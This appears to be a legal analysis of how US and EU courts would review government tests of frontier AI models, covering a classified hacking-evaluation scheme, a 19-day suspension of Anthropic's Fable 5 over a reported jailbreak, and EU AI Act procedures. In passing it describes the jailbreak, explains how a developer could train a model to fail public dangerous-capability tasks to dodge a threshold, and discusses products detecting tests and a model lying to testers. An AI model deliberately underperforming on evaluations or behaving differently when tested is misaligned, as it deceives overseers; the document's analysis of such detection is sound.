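Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, calls for a test of that kind. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold after consulting other officials, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model".

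Under the order, developers can ask whether their model qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but developers have no right to see them. The whole process is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any licensing or preclearance requirement.

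That makes the scheme very hard to challenge in court. Due process applies when the government takes something away, and a company that agrees to a 30-day review has given up the time voluntarily. The label "covered frontier model" has no legal consequence on its own, so it is unlikely to count as the final agency action that a challenger needs under the Administrative Procedure Act. A developer could argue that it agreed only because officials threatened it, but it would need evidence of the threat and a willingness to antagonize the people reviewing its next model.

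Critics see this as the scheme's main fault. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls it "a licensing system in disguise" and in some ways worse than formal licensing, because there is no published standard and nothing for a developer to dispute. Even the Food and Drug Administration, whose approach Cato dislikes, must give technical reasons tied to specific risks.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, De Mooy (2026) wrote in August that the White House intended to keep the whole framework secret. She also wrote that a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had left it unclear when the 30 days start, when officials may extend them and what happens when they run out. She wants developers to receive a written explanation, with narrow redactions for security, and a right of appeal to another authority. She thinks a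 developer should be free to release the model if time runs out, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why.

The case for secrecy is still serious. A good hacking test may contain working attacks, and publishing it could help attackers. It could also show a foreign government which abilities American officials know how to detect. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that early access may let agencies find vulnerabilities and routes to abuse before the public gets the model. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should be classified, but she objects to also hiding the categories of capability, the standard of evidence and the outcomes.

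The Congressional Research Service also points out that making the scheme voluntary has a drawback for the government, because a major developer can decline to take part. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used a power that did not require a developer's consent.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied both inside and outside the United States. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, less than a week after Fable 5 went on sale.

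The letter cited national security authorities but, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), gave no details of the concern. Sy and Hudgins supplied some of them for PBS, reporting that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told White House officials that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

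Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. By its account, the technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. It argued that no developer's safeguards are perfect, so applying the same standard across the industry would halt almost every new release. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair statutory process based on technical facts.

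Anthropic had an interest in describing the jailbreak as trivial. But a *Wall Street Journal* reporter told Sy in an interview that many security experts who had seen the report also thought the government had overreacted. The government has published too little for outsiders to judge whether it did. Some people also wondered whether the order had more to do with Anthropic than with the model, since the company was already in litigation over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

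The shutdown lasted 19 days, by De Mooy's count. It ended after private talks between Anthropic and the White House, and Fable 5 returned with new guardrails that passed more requests to weaker models, according to the Cato Institute. No published ruling or finding explains what made the model too dangerous or what later made it safe enough.

This episode shows why the second *Mathews* factor matters. Engineers could run the same prompts on Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 to test whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere. If officials had sent Anthropic the prompts with a deadline of a day or two, they would have had Anthropic's answer before hundreds of millions of people lost access. They might still have gone ahead, perhaps for good reasons that remain secret. The delay would also have left the jailbreak usable for longer, which would matter if it was as serious as they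 feared.

### What export law takes away

Anthropic could have asked a court whether the Commerce Department's decision was arbitrary if the department had acted under an ordinary regulatory statute, but export-control law removes that option. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts officials who exercise export-control powers from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, including those on public comment, hearings and judicial review. The two exceptions concern penalty proceedings. Without section 4821, an order based on one demonstration of one jailbreak, with no written reasons, would be easy to challenge under *State Farm*.

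A company can still argue that the department lacked authority. Here it might have said that nothing controlled was exported, because a foreigner who types questions into a model on an American server receives answers, not the model. The Cato Institute called the controls "questionable". But courts strike down official action on this ground only when the lack of authority is very clear, and they are cautious about second-guessing security decisions.

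The remaining arguments are constitutional, and *Ralls* would be the obvious precedent. Anthropic had customers and contracts, so it had property to protect. The exemption in section 4821 does not mention constitutional claims. A report by Amazon's researchers may well have been unclassified, so Anthropic could have demanded to see it. The government would have answered that this was an emergency. An emergency might excuse acting before Anthropic could reply, but that argument would weaken with each week that passed without a written explanation.

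If the company had won in court, the judge would probably have followed *Ralls* and ordered the government to disclose its unclassified evidence and consider a reply, but the government could then have reached the same decision. A lawsuit might also have taken longer than the negotiations, which took 19 days. Companies in this position have good reason to settle privately, so courts get few chances to say what the Constitution requires.

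### Test tasks that developers must not see

Even where espionage is not a concern, an agency that hides its test tasks to stop developers from training on them also stops developers from checking the result. On tests for dangerous capabilities, unlike most tests, the developer wants a low score. Suppose security duties apply to any model that solves 40% of 200 hacking tasks, and a model can solve half of all such tasks. If 100 of the tasks are public, the developer could train the model to fail those and leave its other skills alone. Its score would fall from about 50% to about 25%, below the threshold, but the model would be just as dangerous as before. Accidental leaks can have the opposite effect, because a model that has memorised published solutions may cross the threshold without being able to break into anything new.

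One compromise is to publish the method and the threshold but keep the live tasks hidden. De Mooy compares this to the export rules for encryption, which for decades stated the key lengths that triggered controls while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a developer cannot look up its score on tasks it has never seen the way a company can look up its own product's key length. The agency could reduce this problem by publishing a practice set of similar difficulty. With 100 practice tasks, a developer could estimate its score to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to warn most developers but not those near the threshold.

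The hidden tasks would also help the agency detect cheating. If a model were equally likely to solve a task from either set, its scores on 100 practice tasks and 100 hidden ones would seldom differ by more than about 14 percentage points. A model that failed every practice task but solved half of the hidden ones would therefore stand out.

A public method would not satisfy due process by itself, though. The controllers in *Banks* and the teachers in Houston both received general descriptions of the test, and the judges in both cases wanted a way to verify the individual result. An agency could provide one by paying an independent laboratory to repeat the test, or by letting an outside expert inspect the tasks on the developer's behalf under a duty of confidentiality. *Mathews* is a small precedent for using an expert. Eldridge was not allowed to read his own medical reports, but any representative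 he chose could read them, and the Supreme Court did not think the restriction mattered.

The agency could also disclose the tasks that decided the outcome and then retire them. How many it would have to disclose depends on the score. If the threshold is 80 tasks out of 200, a developer whose model solved 82 needs to discredit only three of those successes to fall below it, so it has a reasonable claim to examine all 82. A developer whose model solved 160 would have to discredit 81, so a court might accept disclosure of only a sample.

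These methods work for tasks that are confidential but not classified. If the tasks are classified, *Ralls* gives the developer no constitutional right to see them, even through an expert with a security clearance. Congress would have to create that right.

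## How do European Union courts review tests, thresholds and scientific findings?

European Union judges seldom overrule an institution on a scientific question. They are stricter about whether it considered all the relevant facts and stayed within its powers, and they have struck down test-based rules on both grounds. A company challenging a decision of the European Commission, the EU's executive, starts in the General Court in Luxembourg. Either side can then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

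### Deference with conditions

To prove a manifest error of assessment, a company has to show that the institution's finding is implausible. Producing an expert who disagrees is not enough. Because this standard is hard to meet, the courts insist on careful procedure.

EU courts' close review of procedure in technical cases goes back to *Technische Universität München* (1991). The Technical University of Munich had imported an electron microscope from Japan and wanted an exemption from customs duty, which was available only if no European company made an equivalent. The Commission refused on the advice of a group of experts. The Court of Justice declared the refusal invalid without deciding which microscope was better. It held that procedure matters even more when an institution has discretion over a technical question. The institution must examine every relevant aspect of the case carefully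 and impartially, hear the person affected and give adequate reasons. Nothing showed that the Commission's experts understood the research the microscope was for, and the university had no chance to explain it to them.

In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), the General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, applied similar demands to a health risk. The EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers used to make animals grow faster, because resistant bacteria might spread to people. The EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition did not think the evidence justified a ban, but the court upheld it. The court held that an institution may act before science has proved a risk, though not against a purely hypothetical one. It may also reject its scientists' advice if it gives reasons of at least the same scientific quality.

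The courts have reviewed predictions about companies more strictly. Tetra Laval, whose Tetra Pak business dominated drinks cartons, wanted to buy Sidel, which made machines for producing plastic bottles. The Commission blocked the merger because it expected Tetra to use its strength in cartons to win bottle customers. The General Court annulled that decision, and the Court of Justice agreed in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005). It said judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes all the information needed to assess a complex situation, and whether it can support the conclusion. The evidence has to be especially good when a prediction depends on a long and uncertain chain of events.

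Much of this overlaps with *State Farm*, since an institution that ignored an important problem would risk losing under either system. But American courts defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, whereas *Tetra Laval* requires better evidence as the prediction becomes more speculative. A finding that an AI model is likely to deceive its users would resemble both European cases, because it predicts behaviour, as in *Tetra Laval*, and is meant to prevent harm, as in *Pfizer*. EU judges have not said which approach they would follow.

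EU judges' stated tests may not determine how closely they review uncertain science. Krajewski argues in *On crosswords and jigsaw puzzles* that understanding this also requires looking at the institutions the judges work in.

### The vacuum cleaner tested empty

A 2010 EU directive aimed to help shoppers compare how much energy products consume "during use", and left the Commission to write the details for each type of product. In 2013 the Commission issued a regulation requiring vacuum cleaners to carry a label from September 2014. The label graded energy efficiency and cleaning performance, which laboratories measured with the dust container empty.

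Dyson makes bagless vacuum cleaners that spin dust out of the air. It objected that the label overstated the performance of its rivals' bagged cleaners, because the test used clean machines and these lose suction as they fill up. By Dyson's account, its own machines performed the same with or without dust, so the label did not understate their performance.

The General Court dismissed the challenge in 2015. According to its press release, *Dyson's action for annulment of the regulation on energy labelling* (2015), the judges accepted that a vacuum cleaner works less well as dust builds up, but held that the Commission could not use a test with dust because Dyson had not shown that different laboratories would get the same results from a single sample. Showing that would take a round-robin trial, in which several laboratories test the same machine in turn.

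In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union set aside the main parts of that ruling. The General Court had insisted on a round-robin trial without explaining why Dyson's other evidence, including a report from an accredited testing laboratory, was not enough. It had also wrongly stated that Dyson relied on a test in one laboratory, when Dyson had mentioned several. That mistake alone did not matter much, since tests in several laboratories are not necessarily a round-robin trial.

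The General Court had also answered the wrong question, asking whether the Commission made a manifest error in choosing the empty test. Dyson had argued that the Commission had no power to choose it, because the directive required information about consumption during use. The Court of Justice explained that judges review these two points by different standards. An institution has broad discretion over complex technical choices, but judges must first determine whether it is acting within its powers. EU judges already had that role of policing an institution's powers when *Loper Bright* returned it to American courts.

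The Court of Justice then held that the directive required the Commission to measure performance in conditions "as close as possible to actual conditions of use", which meant testing with some dust in the container. The Commission also had to respect the need for scientifically valid results and accurate information. The parties disputed the factual question of whether any test with dust could meet both requirements, so the Court sent the case back to the General Court.

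The General Court never resolved that factual question. In *Dyson v Commission* (2018), it read the ruling as requiring both some dust in the container and scientifically valid results. Testing with an empty container failed the first condition, so the judges did not consider the second. They added that if no test with dust was sound enough, the Commission could have proposed a change to the directive. They annulled the whole regulation because all the energy information on the label depended on the empty-container test. The Commission did not appeal, according to a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2019).

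Dyson had therefore defeated a test without showing that its results were unreliable. In *Chrysler*, by contrast, the American court rejected the crash dummy because its results were poorly reproducible. Both outcomes depended heavily on the wording of the parent laws. The statute in *Chrysler* required "objective terms", and the directive in *Dyson* required information about consumption "during use". If the directive had told the Commission to choose a suitable test, the judges would have looked for a manifest error, and the test on empty vacuum cleaners would probably have survived.

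An AI benchmark can have the same weakness as the empty-container test. A law might require evaluations to reflect real use, while the regulator tests a model without the search and coding tools that its users normally give it. A challenger could then argue that the regulator had measured something other than what the law required, even if every laboratory got the same scores.

### Was the test with dust any better?

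Dyson then claimed €176.1 million in damages. To succeed, it had to show a "sufficiently serious" breach of EU law, meaning one that an authority exercising ordinary care would not have committed. The General Court therefore returned to the question about dust and examined it at length in *Dyson and Others v Commission* (2021).

Dyson's preferred method came from a 2013 standard issued by CENELEC, the European body for electrical standards. The laboratory measures how well the cleaner picks up dust while gradually filling it with test dust, and stops when one of these things happens:

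- the cleaner's own indicator signals that the container needs emptying;
- the pressure inside the machine has fallen by 40%;
- the laboratory has added 100 grams of dust for each litre of usable space.

A cleaner with a two-litre container might therefore take 200 grams, while a similar machine that clogged early might stop at 60 grams. According to a note in the standard, the stopping point could be anywhere between empty and full. The label was meant for comparing different models, but the judges concluded that the method could not do this fairly, though it could show how one cleaner's performance declined.

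Dyson pointed out that the Commission had adopted the same method in a companion regulation on durability. The General Court saw no contradiction, because the durability rule only required checking whether a vacuum cleaner lasted beyond a fixed limit, while the label had to relate dust pick-up to energy consumption. An AI regulator therefore could not assume that a benchmark good enough for one legal purpose is good enough for another.

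The evidence on reproducibility was mixed. A Dyson employee and an independent expert, who had both worked on the international standard, vouched for the method. But the minutes of that standard's working group recorded concerns about whether different laboratories would get the same results. A round-robin trial reported in 2019 found reproducibility problems as the amount of dust increased. A study for the Commission that year concluded that the uncertainties were too great to adopt a test with a partly filled container.

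The General Court treated the 2019 evidence only as confirmation of difficulties that had existed in 2013. It found "legitimate doubts" about whether the method would give valid and accurate results for labelling. Those doubts fell short of a finding that nobody could reproduce the test, but they were enough to make the Commission's mistake excusable. The Court of Justice dismissed Dyson's final appeal in January 2024, as its press release *Energy labelling of vacuum cleaners* (2024) reports. Dyson had argued that the directive gave the Commission no choice, so any breach had to be serious. The Court of Justice held that a lack of discretion is only one factor, and that difficulty in interpreting a rule can excuse breaking it.

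Dyson got the label annulled after five years but received no compensation. An AI developer that wins an annulment could likewise receive nothing for sales it lost while the rule was in force.

The damages ruling also shows that EU judges may accept very little explanation for a general rule. The regulation's main stated reason for rejecting a test with dust was a promise to review, within five years, whether one had become feasible. The General Court inferred from this promise that the Commission had found the existing method of testing with dust unreliable. An American court applying *State Farm* would be less willing to fill in an agency's reasoning, and the government's main problem in *Ohio v. EPA* was a missing explanation.

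The engineers also worried that cleaners could be designed to behave differently during tests, a concern familiar to AI testers. In 2004 the Commission asked CENELEC for methods that would, as far as possible, prevent cleaners from being programmed to detect a test and react to it. The international working group later discussed machines that might manipulate their electricity consumption during dust tests. A more realistic test can help, but the laboratory usually has to control more conditions.

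### A cancer classification and one density figure

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, medicines and toys. In 2016 France's health and safety agency proposed that the EU classify it as a presumed carcinogen when inhaled. The Committee for Risk Assessment at the European Chemicals Agency recommended a milder category, "suspected" carcinogen, which the Commission adopted in 2019. The classification covered powders in which at least 1% of the particles were no more than 10 micrometres across. Manufacturers, importers and users of the pigment challenged the classification.

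The committee had relied heavily on the Heinrich study, in which rats developed lung tumours after breathing very fine titanium dioxide. The challengers said the rats had inhaled too much. Scavenger cells help clear dust from the lungs, and when they are overloaded, the resulting inflammation can lead to tumours. If the overload was excessive, the study could not reliably support the classification.

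To estimate the overload, the committee needed to know how much space the particles took up in the lungs:

$$V = \frac{m}{\rho}$$

where V is the volume of the particles, m is their mass and ρ is their density. The committee used the density of separate particles. But very small particles of titanium dioxide tend to clump together, and the clumps are less dense than the particles in them. If a clump has half the density, the same mass takes up twice the space. The committee could therefore have judged the overload acceptable when it was not.

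The General Court annulled the classification in November 2022. According to the press release *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022), the judges found that the committee had ignored the clumping, which made its conclusion about the overload implausible. The Commission made the same manifest error by following the committee.

France and the Commission appealed, arguing among other things that the Heinrich study had not been decisive, because the committee had weighed all the available evidence together. The Court of Justice disagreed and, according to ALTIUS's *Titanium dioxide*, held that a committee can consider many studies and still give one of them decisive weight. An AI regulator that cites twenty evaluations but depends on one should therefore expect a court to concentrate on that one.

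France and the Commission had more success arguing that the General Court had wrongly ruled on a scientific question. The Court of Justice's press release, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025), explains that the General Court should not have decided for itself whether the committee's density value was appropriate, because that required a scientific assessment. But the Court of Justice still upheld the annulment in August 2025 because the committee had not considered all the relevant factors. No further appeal is possible.

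Those two kinds of review are hard to separate, because judges cannot say that a committee overlooked a relevant factor without accepting some science about why it is relevant. The distinction still affects what the committee can do next. It could now examine the clumping, explain why the density of separate particles is still the right figure, and recommend the same classification again. If the General Court's approach had stood, the committee would have had much less room to keep that figure.

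Tamara Ćapeta, the court's Advocate General (an independent adviser who proposes a solution before the judges rule), had recommended overturning the annulment of the classification, as Mondaq's *Titanium dioxide* reports. The University of Technology Sydney's *Court rulings increasingly demand scientific certainty, but that's not always possible* (2025) sets out critics' argument that judges lack the expertise to replace a scientific committee's decision where the science is uncertain. That criticism applies more to the General Court's ruling than to the final one, in which the judges faulted the committee for an omission. The D.C. Circuit had found a similar fault in the EPA's computer model of MDI.

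### What makes a hazard "intrinsic"?

The General Court also annulled the classification because it found that titanium dioxide lacked the "intrinsic" property of causing cancer, which EU law requires before officials can classify a substance as a carcinogen. The judges took "intrinsic" to mean a property that the substance has in and of itself. Titanium dioxide was dangerous only as particles of a certain form and size, and in quantities large enough to overload the lungs. The committee itself had written that the hazard was not intrinsic "in a classical sense".

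Ćapeta preferred a broader reading that included hazards arising from a substance's form or physical state. That reading is somewhat persuasive, because the amount someone inhales normally affects their risk, not whether the substance is hazardous. But other dusts that dissolve poorly can harm overloaded lungs similarly, which suggests that the danger comes from the particles' size rather than from titanium dioxide as such. The Court of Justice did not choose between the readings, because the density error was enough to annul the classification.

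The same argument could arise over an AI law that attached duties to a model's "inherent" capabilities. A model might be able to break into a company's network only if a skilled user gives it special software and a large computing budget. On the General Court's literal approach, the developer could argue that the danger comes from the set-up rather than the model. A legislature could avoid this by stating which tools and resources count as part of the model's capability.

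### Thresholds that shift the burden of proof

Some EU laws avoid a detailed assessment by letting officials presume a conclusion from numbers, as the AI Act does with training compute. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) places extra duties on "gatekeepers", companies that have a significant impact on the EU market, run an important gateway between businesses and customers, and hold an entrenched position. The law presumes all of this from the following figures:

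- a market value of at least €75 billion, or annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion for three years;
- at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU;
- user numbers above those levels in each of the last three years.

The Commission designated ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a gatekeeper in September 2023. A company that meets the thresholds is presumed to be a gatekeeper but can argue otherwise. If its arguments do not "manifestly" call the presumption into question, the Commission may reject them without a full investigation. ByteDance argued that most of its value came from China and that its EU turnover was low. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Bytedance's action dismissed by the CJEU*, the General Court held in July 2024 that ByteDance had not substantiated these arguments well enough.

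ByteDance also argued that TikTok was a challenger to established rivals. The judges replied that TikTok had quickly reached half the size of Facebook and of Instagram in the EU, despite the launch of competing services such as Reels and Shorts (quoted in Business Day's *EU court rules TikTok owner ByteDance must keep gatekeeper label*, 2024).

ByteDance also complained, as LexBlog explains, that the Commission had wrongly rejected some evidence because it was not expressed in figures. The General Court accepted that such evidence can count if it bears directly on the presumption. It found some errors in how the Commission had treated ByteDance's arguments, but none that affected the outcome. ByteDance has appealed to the Court of Justice.

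The presumption is hard to rebut, but some companies have done it. In September 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not important gateways, although all three met the user thresholds. After investigations, it reached the same conclusion in February 2024 about Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing and Edge. These companies all succeeded by persuading the Commission, not by going to court. A developer facing a similar presumption would do best to give the regulator its strongest evidence at the start.

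The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives companies less room to challenge a designation. The European Commission can designate a platform as "very large" if it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The platform must then assess and reduce systemic risks. A company cannot avoid designation by showing that its platform is harmless despite its size, but it can dispute the user count or challenge the law itself.

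Zalando, a German fashion retailer, disputed how the Commission counted its users under the Digital Services Act (DSA). It sells its own goods alongside those of outside sellers, and only the outside sellers' listings make it a platform under the DSA. Zalando had reported more than 83 million monthly users but attributed only about 30 million to the outside sellers, based on their share of sales. In September 2025 the General Court ruled that the Commission could count all 83 million, because Zalando could not show which of them had seen only its own goods.

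Zalando also argued that the DSA breached the principle of legal certainty because it did not say clearly enough how to count users, and the Commission had not issued the detailed counting rules that the law allows. The judges thought the law's definition, which includes anyone exposed to a platform's content, was clear enough. American courts have similarly expected businesses to work out what a general term means. In practice, Zalando lost because it did not have the records to prove a lower number. An AI developer that cannot separate the computing power used for one model from the rest of its work could face the same problem. Zalando said it would appeal.

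Amazon challenged the threshold itself, arguing that online marketplaces do not create the systemic risks the DSA is meant to address and that the extra duties infringed fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business. The General Court rejected the challenge in November 2025. It gave the legislature broad discretion and found no manifest error in the view that a marketplace with more than 45 million users could spread illegal products widely. Amazon also said it would appeal. If the ruling stands, a company is unlikely to defeat a numerical threshold in EU legislation merely by showing that it covers some lower-risk services.

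### A counting method in the wrong kind of act

Very large platforms pay an annual fee for their supervision under the DSA. Each fee depends partly on the platform's number of users, so the Commission needed a common way to count users. It put its method in the decisions that set the fees for 2023. Meta and TikTok challenged those decisions, and the General Court annulled them on 10 September 2025.

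The Commission had set out the counting method in the wrong type of legal act. EU legislation can authorise the Commission to adopt a "delegated act", which supplements or amends non-essential parts of a law and which the European Parliament or the Council, representing national governments, can block. It can also authorise an "implementing act", which sets out how to apply the law uniformly. The judges regarded the counting method as an essential element in calculating the fee, so under the DSA the Commission had to adopt it in a delegated act before using it in individual decisions, which were implementing acts.

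The companies did not get their money back straight away because the General Court kept the effects of the decisions in place for up to twelve months, to give the Commission time to adopt the method properly. The Commission described the necessary change as a purely formal correction.

The choice of act still matters in practice, because Parliament and the Council cannot object when the Commission puts a method in an individual decision. The Commission also loses a possible defence, since the General Court in the Dyson damages case counted it in the Commission's favour that neither body had objected to the vacuum-cleaner regulation. The Fifth Circuit reached a comparable result over the FDA's vaping refusals in *NicQuid*. In both the EU and the US, a regulator that first sets out a binding AI test in a decision about one developer risks having a court overturn that decision, even if the test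 is sound.

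## Would decisions under the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models survive review?

Most decisions would probably survive if the Commission followed its own procedure and answered the developer's evidence. The AI Act gives the Commission wide discretion over how to test a model, and for the largest models, the amount of training compute largely settles whether the stricter rules apply. An urgent order to keep a model off the market would be more vulnerable, because the Act does not clearly authorise one. A fine based on what a model tends to do would also be more vulnerable.

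The European Commission has had power to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. In its explanation of its enforcement powers, the Commission says it prefers informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and treats its formal powers as a fallback. It reports no designation, fine or lawsuit there, but does not rule them out. The three challenges below are hypothetical.

The European Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They did not change the articles on classification, evaluation, corrective measures and fines for general-purpose models, but changed how the Commission deals with codes of practice.

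### How a model comes under the stricter duties

The stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51 of the Act, a model is in that class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model that it considers equivalent in capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It must take into account the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's parameters, training data, compute, types of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users.

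Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the condition, or after it learns that the model will. The developer can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the stricter duties apply. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the designation. It therefore has to sue to correct a mistake in the original decision, and the deadline is normally two months.

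Once a model is in the class, Article 55 requires its developer to evaluate it with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. These requirements can conflict, because a new test for deception is unlikely to be standardised yet and may no longer be state of the art by the time it is. A developer accused of using the wrong test would point to this conflict.

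### Testing, corrective measures and fines

Under Article 92, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can test a model itself. The Office can do so when a developer's documents are not enough to show whether the developer is complying, or when the Office is investigating a systemic risk.

The Commission can then ask for changes under Article 93. To request mitigation measures, it needs an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. This standard doesn't require proof that harm will occur, so the *Pfizer* ruling on antibiotics would help the Commission defend such a request. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The clause that lets it request compliance covers Article 53, on documentation, and Article 54, on representatives of foreign developers, but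 not Article 55. A developer that had skipped its Article 55 evaluations could argue that the Commission cannot use that clause to make it run them.

A developer under investigation can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation without a formal finding against them. If most AI cases end this way, the courts will review few of them.

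Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that Alphabet, Google's parent company, could face more than €9 billion. Under Article 101, the Commission must show that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It must also send the developer its preliminary findings and hear from it before deciding.

The Court of Justice has "unlimited jurisdiction" over these fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. In competition cases, EU judges have used this power to change the amount of a fine, but have reviewed the underlying infringement under their ordinary standard. Recital 169, part of the introductory text that helps courts interpret the Act, confirms that companies can also challenge the Commission's other decisions, though judges cannot rewrite a designation.

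### Access to the model and the right to reply

Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the detailed procedure for evaluations and fines. The Commission can ask for the source code, the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it. It can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Its decision must specify the technical means, conditions and deadline for access, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation.

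Outside experts may run the tests. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it considers shared ownership, staff or resources, previous appointments, and contracts with any AI developer during at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert, which is probably unavoidable. Christoph says few people are qualified to assess frontier models. Many of them have probably worked for a developer.

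A developer can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that ground only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. A developer with a reasonable but unproven suspicion of bias would have to wait and raise it in court.

The Commission can also require a developer to switch off logging that would record the tests, as far as this is needed to protect the evaluation. This keeps the test tasks secret, but the developer then has no record of its own and must rely on what the Commission discloses.

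A developer facing a fine gets far more procedural protection than the Houston teachers did. It has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence, and can ask for an extension. It receives every document mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file without redactions if they agree to keep it secret.

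The right of access does not cover the Commission's internal documents, however, and the regulation does not specify whether test logs count as internal. Suppose the preliminary findings cite 12 transcripts in which a model lied to its testers. The developer should receive those 12, but it also needs to know whether the testers ran the model 20 or 2,000 times, and what the model did in the other runs. If the Commission withheld those logs, the developer would have a strong argument that it could not defend itself properly.

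These rules do not apply when the Commission designates a model or asks a developer to withdraw one. A developer would then rely on the general right to be heard in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and on *Technische Universität München*, where the university won because the Commission had not let it explain its research.

### An emergency power that the Act does not mention

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine. The Commission can keep a model off the market if the matter is urgent, there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and it finds a prima facie (apparent) infringement. The regulation does not guarantee the developer a chance to reply first.

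The interim power to stop sales may be the most vulnerable part of the scheme, because Articles 92, 93 and 101 of the AI Act do not mention interim measures. The Commission adopted the regulation under two clauses that let it set out "detailed arrangements" for evaluations, and arrangements and "procedural safeguards" for fines. A developer would argue that a power to stop sales is neither an arrangement nor a procedural safeguard. It could add that the Digital Services Act gives the Commission a similar interim power in the legislation itself, so the legislature knows how to grant one. Parliament and the Council also amended the AI Act 12 days before the Commission adopted the regulation, and did not add such a power for general-purpose models.

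The Commission could reasonably answer that Article 5(3) is just a quicker way of using powers it already has. Article 93 lets it ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and Article 101 lets it fine a developer that refuses. In *Camera Care* (1980), the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases, although the regulation then in force did not mention them. The judges reasoned that the Commission's power to make final decisions would otherwise be ineffective.

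*Camera Care* makes the outcome hard to predict, but the Court found the implied power in that case in legislation, whereas the Commission wrote this one into its own implementing act. The rulings for Meta and TikTok on supervisory fees suggest that this kind of difference matters to EU judges. The Commission would be safer using Article 93 directly and giving the developer a short deadline to respond.

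### Challenging the compute presumption

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. That takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the EU threshold. The developer submits benchmark results showing that its model is far behind the leading models at hacking, biology and working independently. The Commission rejects the argument, and the developer sues.

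Challenging the 10²⁵ threshold itself would be a poor strategy. The General Court gave the legislature broad discretion when Amazon challenged the user threshold in the Digital Services Act, and the legislature also chose the 10²⁵ figure. Article 51 does require the Commission to update the threshold to reflect the state of the art, but only "when necessary".

The developer would do better to argue that its own model is an exception. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission's guidelines let a developer contest the classification by demonstrating, from the model's capabilities, that it presents no systemic risk.

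The Act's definitions support that approach. It defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and a model has such capabilities only if it at least matches the most advanced models. A model clearly behind them should therefore present no systemic risk in the legal sense. If "most advanced" means the most advanced at the time of the decision, this argument becomes easier to make for any given model as the leading models improve.

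*ByteDance* would be the Commission's best precedent, because that case was decided on the ground that the arguments were poorly substantiated, and the AI Act also calls for "sufficiently substantiated" arguments and describes their success as exceptional. But unlike the Digital Markets Act, the AI Act does not use the word "manifestly", so the Commission would probably have to examine the evidence more closely.

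The titanium dioxide ruling would help the developer if the Commission had ignored a relevant result, but not if it had considered the benchmarks and explained why they understated the model's abilities, for example because the developer had tested the model without tools. The Commission should win most such cases, since the developer has to prove its point and the judges will not redo the scientific assessment.

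### Challenging a designation based on benchmarks

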